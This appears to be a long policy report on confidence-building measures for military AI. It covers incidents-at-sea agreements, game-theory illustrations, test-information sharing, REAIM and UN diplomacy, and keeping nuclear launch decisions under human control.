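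Past good behaviour is only limited evidence of future behaviour. If a type of vessel broke the rules in 3% of close encounters, observers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 100 encounters (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The observed encounters may also have been routine, which would make them weak evidence of how the vessel would act in a crisis. Its owner can also change its software overnight, or program it to follow different rules once a war begins. Checking conduct can therefore build confidence that a state is keeping its peacetime promises, but it cannot show what its forces would do in a war.

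### When holding fire is the better choice

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires on it first. A state could announce this posture without waiting for an agreement. They compare this to a driver saying that he will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. The announcement works if both sides mainly want to avoid a crash.

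A simple game shows when that condition holds. Two states have armed vessels in the same waters, and each must decide in advance whether its vessels will hold fire or fire first. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are invented for illustration. The game is the same for its rival.

| | Rival holds fire | Rival fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 4 | 0 |
| Fire first | 3 | 1 |

Peace is worth more to each state than a successful surprise attack, but being the victim of one is the worst result. Let p be the chance that the rival will hold fire. The expected payoffs are:

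Hold fire: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Fire first: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding fire is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means p, the chance that the other state holds fire, must be above one half. A state that puts this chance at 60% expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding fire and 2.2 from firing first. At 40%, it expects 1.6 and 1.8, so firing first is better. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, two states that both prefer peace could end up fighting because neither trusts the other enough.

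If the payoff for a successful surprise attack rises from 3 to 5, firing first is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that the rival holds fire. That is always one point more than holding fire, so even a state that is certain its rival will hold fire does better by attacking. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 4 if both had held fire.

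Confidence-building measures can solve the first problem but not the second. Notice of deployments, regular meetings and a long record of restraint all give a state reason to raise its estimate of p. In the second game a higher p doesn't change the best choice, so the states would have to change the payoffs. One way is to spread weapons across many small vessels, so that enough of them survive a surprise attack to hit back. Lowering the attacker's payoff also helps in the first game. If that payoff falls from 3 to 2, holding fire becomes the better choice once p is above one third.

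Real navies meet many times, so a state that fires first also has to consider how its rival will behave afterwards, which makes restraint easier than in a game played once. But the example leaves out mistakes, which are the main reason for having an agreement. A vessel programmed to fire only in response has to recognise correctly that it is under fire. If each of two such vessels wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 encounters, one of them will fire by mistake in about one in 5,000 of their meetings. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that governments already let captains fire in self-defence, but point out that a person still makes that decision. The old ban on pointing searchlights and weapons at other ships might be even more useful with machines, because it removes some of the actions that software could mistake for an attack.

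A declared posture also has to be believable. A state might claim, for instance, that its machines will start a war if anyone crosses a certain line, and that its own leaders could not stop them. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a rival would believe this.

### Self-enforcing rules and the submarine

The best rules are self-enforcing, meaning that a state harms itself by breaking them. Horowitz and Scharre give two examples from the laws of war. If soldiers pretend to surrender and then attack, the enemy will stop accepting surrenders. If an army announces that it will take no prisoners, enemy soldiers have a strong reason to fight to the death. In both cases the violation brings a short-term gain but makes the rest of the war harder for the side that committed it. In the game, this keeps the attacker's payoff below 4.

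Prize law lost this quality when submarines arrived. A surface warship could stop a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety at little risk to itself. A submarine had to surface to follow the same rules, and there even a merchant ship with a gun could sink it. Submarines were very good at sinking ships without warning, so obeying the rules meant giving up most of their value. States had tried to regulate submarines in the early 20th century but did not adapt the rules, and the First World War brought unrestricted submarine warfare.

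The game simplifies this history, because Germany and Britain did not have the same incentives. Britain depended on imports by sea and had the stronger surface fleet, so Germany had much more to gain from breaking the rules. An agreement on autonomous systems could also fail if one side relied on them far more than the other.

The submarine's history suggests that rules should not take away a new weapon's main advantage. If an autonomous vessel had to get approval by radio before firing, it would be useless whenever an enemy jammed the link, so states would probably abandon the rule once a war began. Keeping a minimum distance from other ships in peacetime would be much less of a disadvantage. The 1972 agreement made a similar allowance by covering submarines only while they are on the surface, since they could not signal their position under water without giving up their concealment.

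### Markings and off-limits areas

States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Marking ships to prevent mistakes is a very old idea. In 1297 the king of England and the count of Flanders agreed that each ruler's ships would fly flags with his coat of arms, as Griffiths recounts.

A mark showing how autonomous a vessel is would be much harder to trust than a flag. Horowitz and Scharre contrast such a mark, which anyone can paint on a hull, with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, which the pilot cannot fake. A government might mark a remotely controlled vessel as autonomous so that it could later blame the software for an attack. It might also mark an autonomous vessel as remotely controlled if it thought rivals would be more careful around a vessel under human control.

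Even a mark used in good faith could mislead, since autonomy has no agreed definition and how autonomous a vessel is can change during a mission. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own systems, with fatal results, and outsiders know much less. They warn that a signal that people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

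A mark that showed only whether anyone was aboard would be simpler. Rivals could see whether an attack would endanger a crew, and investigators could check the mark after an incident. A state would rarely want to label a crewed ship as uncrewed, because that would put its sailors in danger. But it might well label a drone as crewed to protect it, so this mark would also need some penalty for lying.

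States could also ban autonomous systems from some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several states claim. Radar and satellites can show whether a surface vessel has entered such an area, but they are much less useful for detecting underwater drones. A ban on all uncrewed vessels would be easier to check, because observers could not tell which ones were autonomous.

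Off-limits areas would help most in the places where they are hardest to agree on. A government that withdrew its drones from disputed waters might seem to be giving up its claim. The problem is especially difficult in exclusive economic zones, where a country controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China argues that it can restrict foreign military activity in its zone, and the United States rejects this. If the United States agreed to keep its drones out, it would come close to accepting the Chinese position. Horowitz and Scharre think off-limits areas are most practical where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

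### Why incidents between the United States and China continued

The most obvious objection to the proposal is that the United States and China already have such agreements, yet their forces still have dangerous encounters. In 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual talks like those under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after their emergency landing. Griffiths concludes that the agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

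The 1998 agreement had no system of signals. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, confirmed that they would use the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which provides one. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radars. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. According to Marine Link, American officials told reporters that year that the new agreements had helped prevent anything as serious as two incidents from 2013 and 2014. This is weak evidence, because it covers only about a year and comes from one of the parties. Dangerous encounters continued, and in 2023 a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber.

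Several things may explain why these agreements worked less well than the one with Moscow. Winkler stresses that the two governments disagree about what counts as international waters. They also publicise each other's misconduct, which makes it very hard for an admiral to admit a mistake in private. Because the agreements are only between defence ministries, Beijing has often suspended the contacts, usually over Taiwan. Winkler therefore recommends a new accord between the two presidents.

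Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the US Pacific Command, opposed an American agreement with China modelled on the 1972 one. He argued that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese fisheries and ocean agencies, which a deal between navies would not cover. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the towed cable of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency halt. Pedrozo also thought that the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions were enough. He further argued that an agreement would give undue prestige to a navy with no aircraft carriers, but China soon acquired one.

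Some of the encounters were probably deliberate. Winkler quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo as saying of Chinese forces, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive". A safety agreement can't do much to prevent that. In 2014 an American naval official told gCaptain that the new code of signals would not stop a side that was looking for trouble. A state that uses the risk of a collision to push others out of an area is playing something like the second game, in which a player gains by breaking the rules.

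This objection is a good reason not to expect an autonomous incidents agreement to end harassment in the South China Sea. It is a weaker argument against using one to prevent accidents, because even a government that orders its forces to intimidate a rival seldom wants them to kill anyone by mistake. Autonomous systems add new ways for such accidents to happen. The history suggests that an agreement should cover coastguards and other state agencies as well as navies, and that the parties should discuss violations in private.

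### Work on the proposal since 2021

Some Chinese officers have shown interest in the general idea. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States covering military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, held a workshop on the proposal with officials, military officers, scholars and AI company staff. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, published a participant's account. Thomas Shugart and Scharre led a discussion of a draft paper on encounters between American and Chinese forces in the air and at sea, 5 to 15 years in the future. The draft covered all uncrewed systems, partly because nobody can tell from a distance whether a drone is autonomous or remotely piloted.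 Many remotely piloted drones may also start operating autonomously if they lose contact.

The draft raised practical questions that the 2021 paper had left open, including whether it would be enough for autonomous vessels to follow the ordinary collision rules and how states could share the results of accident investigations. It also noted that the 2014 memorandum's definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed ones. If so, the memorandum's rules against aiming weapons and other dangerous behaviour may not apply to uncrewed vessels, where they are most needed.

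Schneider then ran an exercise set in 2030, in which China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems nearby. Different groups imagined how the crisis would develop with different confidence-building measures already in place. The participant wrote that the exercise exposed several areas for improvement but gave no results for the groups, so the account is not evidence that any particular measure works. One person at the workshop guessed that the participants had spent more hours on such measures that day than everyone before them combined.

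In his 2026 article, Horowitz still proposes that states negotiate the agreement, perhaps by building on American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime, when both sides have reason to warn each other about new systems. But he notes that sharing information to make a rival's systems more reliable also makes them more effective, and that the United States may be especially cautious about sharing it with China.

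No government appears to have adopted an autonomous incidents agreement. The United States and China could take a smaller step by stating that their 2014 rules apply to uncrewed ships and aircraft. Neither side would have to disclose any software or define autonomy.

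## Sharing information about military AI: principles, testing and dialogue

Rules for encounters at sea can work even if neither navy knows how the other tests its software. But a government would have less to fear from a neighbour's armed patrol vessel if it had good reason to think that the owner had tested it thoroughly and would be honest about a malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS paper discusses eight ways for governments to reassure each other like this without limiting any weapon. Four are general statements and talks, and four concern testing and safety research.

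### Principles and codes of conduct

A government can publish principles for its own armed forces. In early 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five, which require its AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Publishing them was easy and revealed no technical secrets. A rival could learn from them that senior American officials had thought about the risks. Citing them may also help an American official hold back an unreliable system.

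A government's AI principles are misleading if it does not follow them. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state that praises AI ethics while using AI for repression. Other governments then have less reason to believe that state, and if nobody objects, the principles may lose their value for everyone.

A code of conduct is a set of written rules for adopting military AI that several governments agree on. The rules need not be legally binding. Each government shows the others what it is willing to promise. The negotiations can fail over details, or unhappy governments can start rival ones, as happened with codes for cyberspace. A vague code might also reduce the pressure to agree on anything more specific. If a state gives up a useful system because it trusts the code, a rival that cheats gains an advantage. Horowitz and Scharre think this danger is greater for democracies, which often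 have strict internal procedures for complying with the agreements they sign.

### Talks between experts and between militaries

Track II dialogues are security talks between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Some on military AI were already under way in 2021. Participants can explain how people on their side think about a problem and try out ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to make an offer. Because they speak only for themselves, mistaken or evasive statements do little harm, but governments also have little reason to change their plans in response to what they say. A listener may still mistake a private opinion for a hint of official policy. The benefit may come years later, if some of the experts take government jobs.

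Officers who talk to their counterparts directly can ask more specific questions. Before the patrol vessel entered disputed waters, the neighbour's navy could ask the vessel's owner how it would respond to a coastguard ship. The two sides could also discuss worrying investments, such as automation in nuclear forces. They face less pressure in private to look strong for an audience at home. But an honest answer may reveal a weakness, and a false one can do more harm than in a Track II dialogue because the other navy may rely on it.

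Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that military talks are hardest to hold when trust is lowest, which is when they would help most. China, for example, has repeatedly suspended defence contacts over Taiwan.

### When a statement is cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice, commits the speaker to nothing and cannot be checked. Careful and careless navies both want their rivals to believe that they test their vessels carefully. If both would say so, a rival learns almost nothing from the claim.

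Here is an example with invented figures. A government thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour's navy tests carefully. It also thinks that 95% of careful navies would publish a statement about the importance of testing, and that 90% of careless ones would too. When the neighbour publishes one, the chance that it is careful barely changes:

P(careful given statement) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

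Now suppose the neighbour invites foreign observers to a trial of its patrol vessel and lets them choose some of the test situations. Perhaps only 60% of careful navies would do this, because secrecy might stop the rest, and perhaps 10% of careless navies would risk an embarrassing failure.

P(careful given invitation) = (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

An action is convincing evidence of careful testing to the extent that a careful navy is more likely to take it than a careless one. By the same calculation, a navy that sends no invitation still has a 31% chance of being careful, so not sending one does not prove that its testing is bad.

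Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments back up their statements with major investments in testing. Such investments make the statements more believable if careless governments would not spend the money. Announcing that a weapon had failed a trial and would enter service a year late would probably be more convincing, because a careless government would want the weapon in service sooner.

Non-binding, unverified statements are still useful when nobody gains by lying. A navy that announces which radio channel its vessels monitor wants other ships to use that channel, so they can safely believe the announcement.

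### What governments could disclose about testing

The four measures on testing and safety research reveal different things and can mislead in different ways.

| Measure | What a government discloses | What a rival might conclude | Cost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | That its leaders value testing | It is less likely to rush a weapon into service | Very low | Leaders may praise testing but allow shortcuts |
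| Published test procedures | Who tests a system, when, and who approves it | Its systems have to pass real checks | Rivals may copy the procedures | There may be secret exceptions |
| Common test standards | Which shared practices it accepts | Both sides mean the same thing by "tested" | Rivals may build more reliable weapons | Nobody can verify or enforce compliance |
| Joint civilian safety research | Civilian methods and results | The two countries can cooperate | Results may have military uses | Civilian work may say little about weapons |

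These measures could all help prevent a race to the bottom on safety by easing fears that a rival will deploy first. But disclosure could also backfire, because a government that learned how long its rival's tests took might see a chance to get ahead.

The United States encourages other countries to review whether new weapons are legal under the laws of war, but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar approach to testing AI systems, which would involve describing the testing process without revealing what any system can do. Their model for joint civilian research is the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, which was meant to promote cooperation between American and Soviet civilian scientists.

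Horowitz and Scharre argue that engineers discover faults through experiments and that tested weapons work better. This is their reply to critics who might object that too much emphasis on testing discourages experiments. They see little harm in testing delays during peacetime, but in wartime such delays may lead to deaths, and a state might abandon procedures it had faithfully followed.

### Helping a rival makes its weapons better

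If these measures succeed, the rival's systems will have fewer accidents and will also fight better. Suppose foreign testers help a navy discover that its patrol vessel mistakes searchlights for gunfire. Correcting the fault makes an accidental shooting less likely, but it also makes the vessel harder to deceive in a war. Horowitz and Scharre do not try to settle which effect is larger, but they say that governments would have to weigh the two.

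Whether a state should help a rival test its military AI depends partly on how likely the two are to go to war. As a rough calculation, suppose the help would lower the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and such an accident would do 100 units of harm, including the risk that it starts a war. The help then prevents an average of one unit of harm a year. Suppose also that the rival's better weapons would add 50 units to the helper's losses if the two countries fought. At a 2% yearly chance of war, they would add an average of 0.02 × 50, or one unit, a year. With these numbers, the help is worth giving only if the yearly chance of war is below 2%.

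This suggests that countries expecting to fight each other have the least reason to help with testing. But accidents between them are also more likely to lead to war. If that doubled the harm from an accident to 200 units, the help would be worth giving as long as the yearly chance of war was no more than 4%. These figures are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them, especially the chance of war.

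Governments can reduce the problem by choosing carefully what to share. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on general-purpose models, argues that work on a model's safety is separate from work on its capabilities. For example, a language model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. AI companies often publish their safety research while keeping their capabilities research secret.

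The distinction is much less clear for weapons. If a targeting system's main danger is that it misidentifies ships, making it safer and making it more accurate are the same task. Advice on how to stop a system helps a rival less in battle than advice on accuracy. Two navies could agree, for instance, that every vessel should have a safe response to losing its radio link and that engineers should repeat the tests after each software update. They would have to keep the details secret, because an enemy that knew a vessel went home when it lost contact could jam its radio to make it leave.

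The information that is safest to share is often the least convincing. A chart showing which office approves a weapon reveals little sensitive information, but it is also weak evidence that the weapon is safe.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have mostly chosen the least demanding measures, such as principles and general talks. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at The Hague in February 2023. It is a voluntary statement that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command, and that states should minimise accidents and unintended bias.

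Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by November 2023. China and Russia were not among them. The Lieber Institute at West Point reprints the declaration with a commentary under the same title. In it, the endorsing states acknowledge that people interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" in different ways. Allowing for different interpretations made the declaration easier to sign, but two signatories could apply the same promise to different weapons.

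The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding document. The table's figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis by RSIS, a Singapore research school. Those for the latest come from the official list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

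| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration at first. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing. States also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". This resembles Horowitz and Scharre's idea of publishing test procedures, but the exception lets each government decide how much to reveal.

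RSIS attributes the fall in support partly to the summit's postponement from 2025 and partly to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. The document also left out several proposals from an expert commission set up through the summits, including one for a permanent forum for dialogue. Horowitz was a member of the commission. Nobody had announced a fourth summit when the third ended.

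The number of signatures matters less for preventing accidental war than whether both sides of a rivalry have signed. Greece and Turkey are both on the Spanish list, but most well-known rivalries have only one side on it. Ukraine endorsed the document without Russia, South Korea without North Korea, Pakistan without India, and the Philippines without China.

### The United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands have also sponsored a yearly resolution on military AI at the UN General Assembly. The United States supported it in 2024 but voted against it in November 2025, when a committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI.

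That resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of this kind on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but most participants thought the talks should continue.

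On 30 October 2026, the committee approved a new version with the support of 171 states, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Support for the resolution has grown while support for the REAIM document has shrunk, probably in part because voting for more talks commits a government to less than endorsing 20 principles.

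Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons could lead to arms control. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Even without a treaty, a shared definition could help governments exchange information, since they could describe their systems in the same terms.

The talks then stalled in November, when countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Activists accused countries including Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

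### Where the major powers stand

American diplomacy on military AI has changed. The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023 but voted against the UN resolution in 2025, and in 2026 it did not endorse the A Coruña document or attend the Geneva talks. Its stated objection was to international control of AI, and it did not reject testing or human responsibility. These decisions do not change Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons. But foreign governments that saw the American principles as a sign of caution now have more reason to doubt them.

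China has been less consistent. It signed the Call to Action in 2023 and recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. It signed neither of the later REAIM documents, though its representative at A Coruña promised more communication with all countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. It was not among the five states that opposed the UN resolution in 2025.

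Russia has opposed most of these efforts but wants to influence how the UN deals with AI. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the text excludes military uses.

All three countries have put money into a smaller project, a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened in the summer of 2026. Its director says that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all contributed, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR planned to start a forum on military AI within the centre in October, though the director was vague about what it would do. Paying for research is a weak commitment, but it keeps open a place where experts from all five countries could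 meet.

With so many parallel efforts, governments can choose the least demanding one, which is the problem Horowitz and Scharre saw in cyberspace. RSIS argues that the UN resolutions don't compete with REAIM, because the same two countries sponsor both and use the UN to reach more states. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, suggests that the June talks could grow into a single forum, though the great powers' reluctance would probably make this difficult.

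### What the 2023 workshop proposed

General-purpose models raise a different problem because the UN talks on autonomous weapons deal only with weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence for a general is not obviously a weapon, but it could still affect whether a crisis leads to war. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on measures for such models. The participants came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues describe the results:

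- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- model and system cards, which are documents about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people trace where an image or recording came from;
- joint exercises, in which participants attack a model to find its faults or act out a crisis;
- sharing datasets and tests.

Companies had already begun to do some of this. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, several months before the proceedings appeared, and had released some of its tests for others to use. In 2022, Adobe had released free tools that let developers attach and check information about an image's origin. Such tools help only if people use them, and Indian and Pakistani broadcasters still showed AI-generated war reports in May 2025.

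Incident sharing has become more common. Anthropic published an account of the Chinese state-sponsored group that used its software for hacking, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access to records of the attack on Hugging Face. Company staff also took part in the 2023 CNAS workshop, which included a simulated crisis in the South China Sea. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies have published test results showing how eight American and Chinese models respond to nuclear crises. Governments have been slower to set up hotlines for AI, though the United States and China discussed an alert system in September 2026.

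Most information sharing therefore consists of public disclosures by companies, without any agreement between rival states. A foreign government can read a system card, but the card describes the model the company sells. It may contain little about a version that an army has retrained on secret data and connected to its own sensors.

### Why private developers complicate matters

During the Cold War, governments controlled the ships and missiles they made promises about. With general-purpose AI, a private company usually knows how the model was built and where it fails, while the military knows how it uses the model, so neither alone can give a rival a complete account. A defence ministry could sincerely promise careful testing without knowing that its supplier had changed the model the week before.

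Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Describing a model's faults might reassure a foreign navy, but it could also help a competitor or drive away customers. A state's endorsement of the Political Declaration does not by itself bind the companies that supply its armed forces, so the government would have to put the same requirements into laws or contracts. The government has even less control over a model that anyone can download. The developer may not know which armies use it, and each army can modify it and decide whether and how to test it.

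UNIDIR is trying to involve companies through voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour, and planned to consult software developers, defence firms and investors in October 2026. Its director argues that companies' design decisions help determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable. Companies can sometimes act when governments are not talking, and Shoker and colleagues point out that many of the workshop's measures need only the developers' cooperation.

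A company cannot speak for its government. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, their developer could publish its records but might not know whether the US government had ordered the attack. American officials would know, but they would need the company to explain what the agents had done.

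## Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Most governments' promises about military AI are too broad to rule out any particular system. They have been more specific about nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will control the decision to use them. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed one agreement to keep every launch decision under human control and another to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines, aircraft and other vehicles that are meant to return from their missions.

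### What the two agreements would rule out

An agreement on launch decisions would forbid any system that could fire nuclear weapons by itself. The best-known precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how it worked in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the link to the Soviet leadership no longer worked, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

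In that account, a person still made the final decision. A loosely worded agreement might therefore allow Perimeter, even though the officer would have had little information beyond the system's conclusion that the leaders were dead. To rule out such a system, states would have to agree on who must decide and what that person needs to know.

The agreement on uncrewed vehicles would cover submarines, fighters, bombers and mobile missile launchers. It would exempt missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which have always been uncrewed. It makes this distinction because a crew on board can refuse to launch if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had deployed an uncrewed launch vehicle with nuclear weapons, and a ban is easier to agree on before any state has one. American commanders were already sceptical of such vehicles. In 2016 General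 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop".

Russia's Poseidon doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a nuclear-powered underwater drone about 24 metres long, with a nuclear warhead and a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. It does not come back, so the proposed ban would seem to exempt it as a torpedo. But according to Horowitz, it could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years and attack on a signal. While waiting, it would be an armed vehicle with nobody on board, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. A better rule might cover any nuclear weapon that can wait outside its base without a crew nearby.

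Poseidon does not seem to have entered service yet. President Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had run for a time. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, six years after it was due to join the fleet. In July 2026 Putin still described putting Poseidon on combat duty as a goal, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Russian experts cited by the Chinese news site Phoenix expect the first ones to be on duty before 2030. Nearly all of this comes from Russian sources, which have reason to exaggerate the weapon's progress.

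### The case for automatic retaliation

A state may fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Automatic retaliation could deter such an attack by removing the attacker's hope of escaping punishment. It could also reduce the pressure on the state's own leaders to launch on a doubtful warning before they lost the chance. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system of this kind because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving too little time to respond. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea and called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision".

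A simple model shows how automatic retaliation could calm a leader. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, and s the chance that the country could still retaliate if its leader waited and the attack was real. Assume that starting a nuclear war by mistake and losing the ability to retaliate are equally bad. Launching at once then looks better to the leader when:

q × (1 − s) > 1 − q

If s is 50%, the leader launches when the warning is more than 67% likely to be real. If an automatic system raises s to 95%, that threshold rises to 95%. A leader who thought the warning was 90% likely to be real would launch in the first case and wait in the second. Most leaders would probably consider an accidental nuclear war the worse outcome, which would raise both thresholds. A secure ability to retaliate would still make waiting easier.

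This is a good argument for secure retaliation, but a weaker one for automating it. Submarines on patrol also raise s, as does giving launch authority to officers who are likely to survive. An automatic system could also fire by mistake. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 3%.

The argument is strongest for states with few other ways to protect their forces. Horowitz expects countries that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Uncrewed submarines and bombers might attract them for the same reason, since they could stay hidden or airborne longer than crewed ones. Autocrats may have a further motive, because automation removes the risk that an officer who secretly opposes the regime will refuse an order to launch.

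A vulnerable state might therefore refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little harm to the other signatories, because most states would sign only if they already intended to keep people in control. They are probably right about the military balance, since a secret automatic system would not weaken a rival's forces. But the system could still launch at the rival by accident. A secret system would deter nobody, although it might reassure the leaders who knew about it.

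### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read an ambiguous warning from Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces there.

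They then read a more explicit version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. People stayed in control of the launch in the non-automated version, while in the automated version AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one of these two versions, and the MPs read both in random order.

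In the first survey, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the ambiguous warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft despite the threat was 54% when it was ambiguous and 45% when it was explicit. Automation made the explicit threat more credible, raising the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin was 20% with automation and 11% without it.

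The automated version in the first survey said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second survey because a real system might let people override it. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs read the same wording as the second group. The table gives their average answers.

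| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the other explicit threat, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. But the second public survey found the reverse, with a clear effect on credibility and no clear effect on willingness to back down. The effect of automation therefore looks small and unreliable when the wording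 is less dramatic.

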